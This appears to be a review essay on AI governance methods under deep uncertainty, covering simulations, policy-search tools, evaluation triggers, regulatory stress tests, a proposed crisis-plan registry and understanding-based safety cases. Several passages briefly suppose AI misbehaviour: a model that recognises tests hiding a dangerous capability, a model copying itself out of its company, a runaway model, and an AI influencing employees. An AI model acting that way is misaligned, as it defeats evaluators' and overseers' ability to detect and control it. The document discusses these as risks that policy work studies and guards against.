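*Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, based on a 2022 talk, introduces the tools to policy researchers. The tools simulate governments, companies and users who each follow their own rules, then search for policies that meet several goals across many futures. The paper is the first of two articles in the series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, and the second applies the tools to AI governance. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance. It recommends simulation mainly for finding side effects and seeing how people might adapt to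 a rule, since the models are too simple to predict much.

Two working models cover parts of the problem. One of them, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), combines a model of how computing power improves AI with models of automation and economic growth. Anyone can change its assumptions online and see how the simulated economy responds. A planner could use it to test investment policies, but it does not simulate catastrophes.

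Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, built something closer to a policy search. They studied political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism caused by AI in the media. For political manipulation, members of the public had suggested measures that the researchers condensed to 31, such as teaching digital literacy in schools. These can be combined in more than two billion ways, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best combinations found so far. It scored each combination by

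$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D$,

where $M$ is the reduction in harm, $C$ is the cost as judged by the researchers, and $D$ is public support. The user chooses the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. With equal weights, the search picked only a few cheap and popular measures. With more weight on reducing harm, it picked many.

Barnett and colleagues estimated $M$ by having a language model rewrite three short stories about each harm as though the government had adopted the measures. Another model, adjusted to match the ratings of ordinary people, scored how severe and widespread the harm seemed in the original and rewritten versions. They say that this measures perceived harm, not actual harm. A policy therefore scores well if the language model can write a convincing story in which it works. This method may help in choosing which ideas to study further, but three stories per harm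 are a poor substitute for the thousands of futures in the Colorado study.

Nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of AI catastrophe. Analysts would not need to agree on a single model to do one. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models and involving the public in the analysis. One team could build a simulation on the assumptions of *AI 2027* and another on those of *AI as Normal Technology*, then check which policies fail in either. A policy that succeeded in both could still fail in a future that neither simulation covers.

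For smaller questions, analysts may already be able to find the conditions under which a plan would fail without estimating any probabilities, as they did for Lake Powell. Suppose a government plans to start work on a safeguard when a model reaches 12.5% of a dangerous capability. If its tests are accurate, the safeguard will be late whenever it takes longer to build than the capability takes to double three times. If the tests show only half the true capability, the safeguard will be late whenever it takes longer than two doublings. But this calculation covers only timing and assumes that the safeguard will work.

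### Triggers and stress tests for AI

A trigger needs an indicator that remains informative as the danger approaches. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years, and that answers to widely used tests have leaked into training data. They recommend tests with new questions every month and some questions that developers never see. They also think annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s.

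They suggest combining several imperfect signs. If each of three independent tests has a 70% chance of detecting a dangerous capability, acting when any one of them is positive catches it 97% of the time. If each also has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the same rule produces a false alarm 27% of the time. That rate is easier to accept when the response is an extra safeguard than when it is a pause. A model that recognises tests could also hide the capability from all three, in which case the tests are hardly independent.

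A supervisor running a stress test needs the power to obtain information and to make a company respond to bad results. The Federal Reserve has both powers over large banks. A government could use a similar test to examine AI companies as well as their models. For example, it could assume that someone has stolen a model and find out how long the company would take to notice and what the company could still do by then. Without the authority to demand changes, the government would learn about a weakness but could not make the company fix it.

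RAND has run something similar as a voluntary exercise. Girven says his team held 52 two-hour sessions based on nine imagined AGI crises, with officials, researchers and people from industry. The players spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which works out at about 13 people per session. Such exercises can reveal that nobody knows whom to call. They don't show whether the real organisations would act as the players did, and they impose no requirements on anyone.

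### The coordination gap

AI companies' safety policies mostly describe how to prevent a disaster. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that these policies neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Even a safeguard that works 99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent dangerous situations.

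The policies also sort dangers into categories, but a real crisis may not fit any of them. A model might copy itself out of a company but fail to improve itself further, or a cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biological laboratory. Mengesha finds no agreed procedure for such cases. Each company has reason to underinvest in such a procedure, because it would bear the cost while everyone else shared the benefit.

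Older fields have developed ways to coordinate. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so people in different countries can interpret a report without first negotiating what it means. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain health threats within a fixed time. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

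Mengesha gives three reasons why this will be harder for AI. AI incidents do not fall into clear categories. They could become too severe, and move too fast, for institutions to learn from mistakes. And the institutions would have to exist before the first major disaster, although disasters are usually what motivate people to create them.

Mengesha recommends a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would describe a set of possible crises and ask AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies to file their plans. Each would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps in the plans and conflicts among them. For instance, an AI company might expect its cloud provider to shut down a runaway model, while the provider was waiting for instructions from the company. The Bank of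 England found a similar problem in finance, where firms were counting on loans that banks did not intend to make.

The authority could reward good plans with access to public contracts, and companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha accepts that companies might still file impressive plans they cannot carry out, or influence which scenarios the authority chooses. Rival countries may also refuse to share their plans, so the registry could start within one country or between allies.

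Mengesha supports the proposal partly by citing Barrett and Dannenberg's climate games, saying that cooperation collapses when people are unsure how others will respond. But the students in those games announced pledges in advance and cooperation still failed, so the games don't show that disclosure would fix the problem. A registry may work better during a crisis, when the danger is visible and the participants mainly need to avoid interfering with each other. It is less likely to persuade companies to pay for prevention beforehand.

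Mengesha also recommends RDM for testing such plans against many futures, and wants some triggers to be based on harm to society as well as a model's abilities. A trigger based on harm can be useful for starting an emergency response, but it comes too late to prevent that harm, like waiting for the first serious flood before deciding to build a barrier.

### Rival narratives and a check on detail

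Narratives are easier to apply to AI than simulations, because people can write them without a tested model of the system. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* already offer rival accounts in the public debate. A company deciding whether its own AI model is safe enough to release may have no rival account to consider, so someone outside the release team needs the time, information and authority to argue for one.

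One way to check a detailed story is to list the steps it requires. If a story has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely, the whole story is only about 35% likely. This weakens any single detailed account of an AI catastrophe, as well as any safety argument that depends on ten separate assumptions. But a catastrophe can happen by a route that nobody described, whereas a company's safety argument has to cover every serious route.

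### Making understanding part of the decision

Companies often set out such an argument in a *safety case*, a structured document that links evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough to use. In the past, a good safety case showed that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues think we can no longer assume this, because companies are in a hurry and can use AI to write convincing documents. They propose that companies should also have to show that the people making the decision understand enough to make it.

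The decision-maker has to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why she is making this decision rather than another. The company first checks whether the written argument is consistent and supported by evidence, whether its simplifications are accurate enough for this decision, and whether it fits what people in other fields know. It also checks whether the argument looks consistent only because someone left out awkward facts.

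The decision-maker then writes a statement about her understanding of the case. She has to show that she can explain it, follow its reasoning, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and say how she would revise it. For parts she can't follow, she may rely on an expert if she can justify trusting them. She also lists what she doesn't understand and whether her decision depends on it.

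A small team tried the method for 12 weeks by playing roles at the fictional robotics company, which wanted a Gemini coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. Google DeepMind's safety case did not fit, so the team narrowed the agent's use and added controls. Eventually, instead of asking whether to deploy the agent, the team asked whether to invest in more controls and evidence. When it compared its case with guidance on human insiders, it noticed it had overlooked that the AI might influence employees. It also found that its main safety target, a probability of one in 10,000, had not been derived from anything.

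These discoveries are useful, but the method's developers made them themselves, using a fictional company. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but never gave them to anyone, so nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from a well-rehearsed answer. The trial also had no comparison group, and an ordinary careful review might have found the same problems.

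Barrett and colleagues then sketched how the method would apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The case had to rely more on theory and indirect evidence because there were no direct measurements of a particular system. Barrett and colleagues suggest that learning that people cannot understand a very advanced AI could itself be useful to a decision-maker.

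Under the proposal, a decision-maker who lacks some essential understanding must acquire it, find someone she has good reason to trust, or withhold the decision. Whether this is useful depends on what happens when she withholds it. A company doesn't deploy a model if its chief executive withholds the decision to deploy, but companies can usually carry on if a government withholds a decision to regulate. A government that wants poor understanding to count against releasing a model would have to require companies to demonstrate their understanding first.
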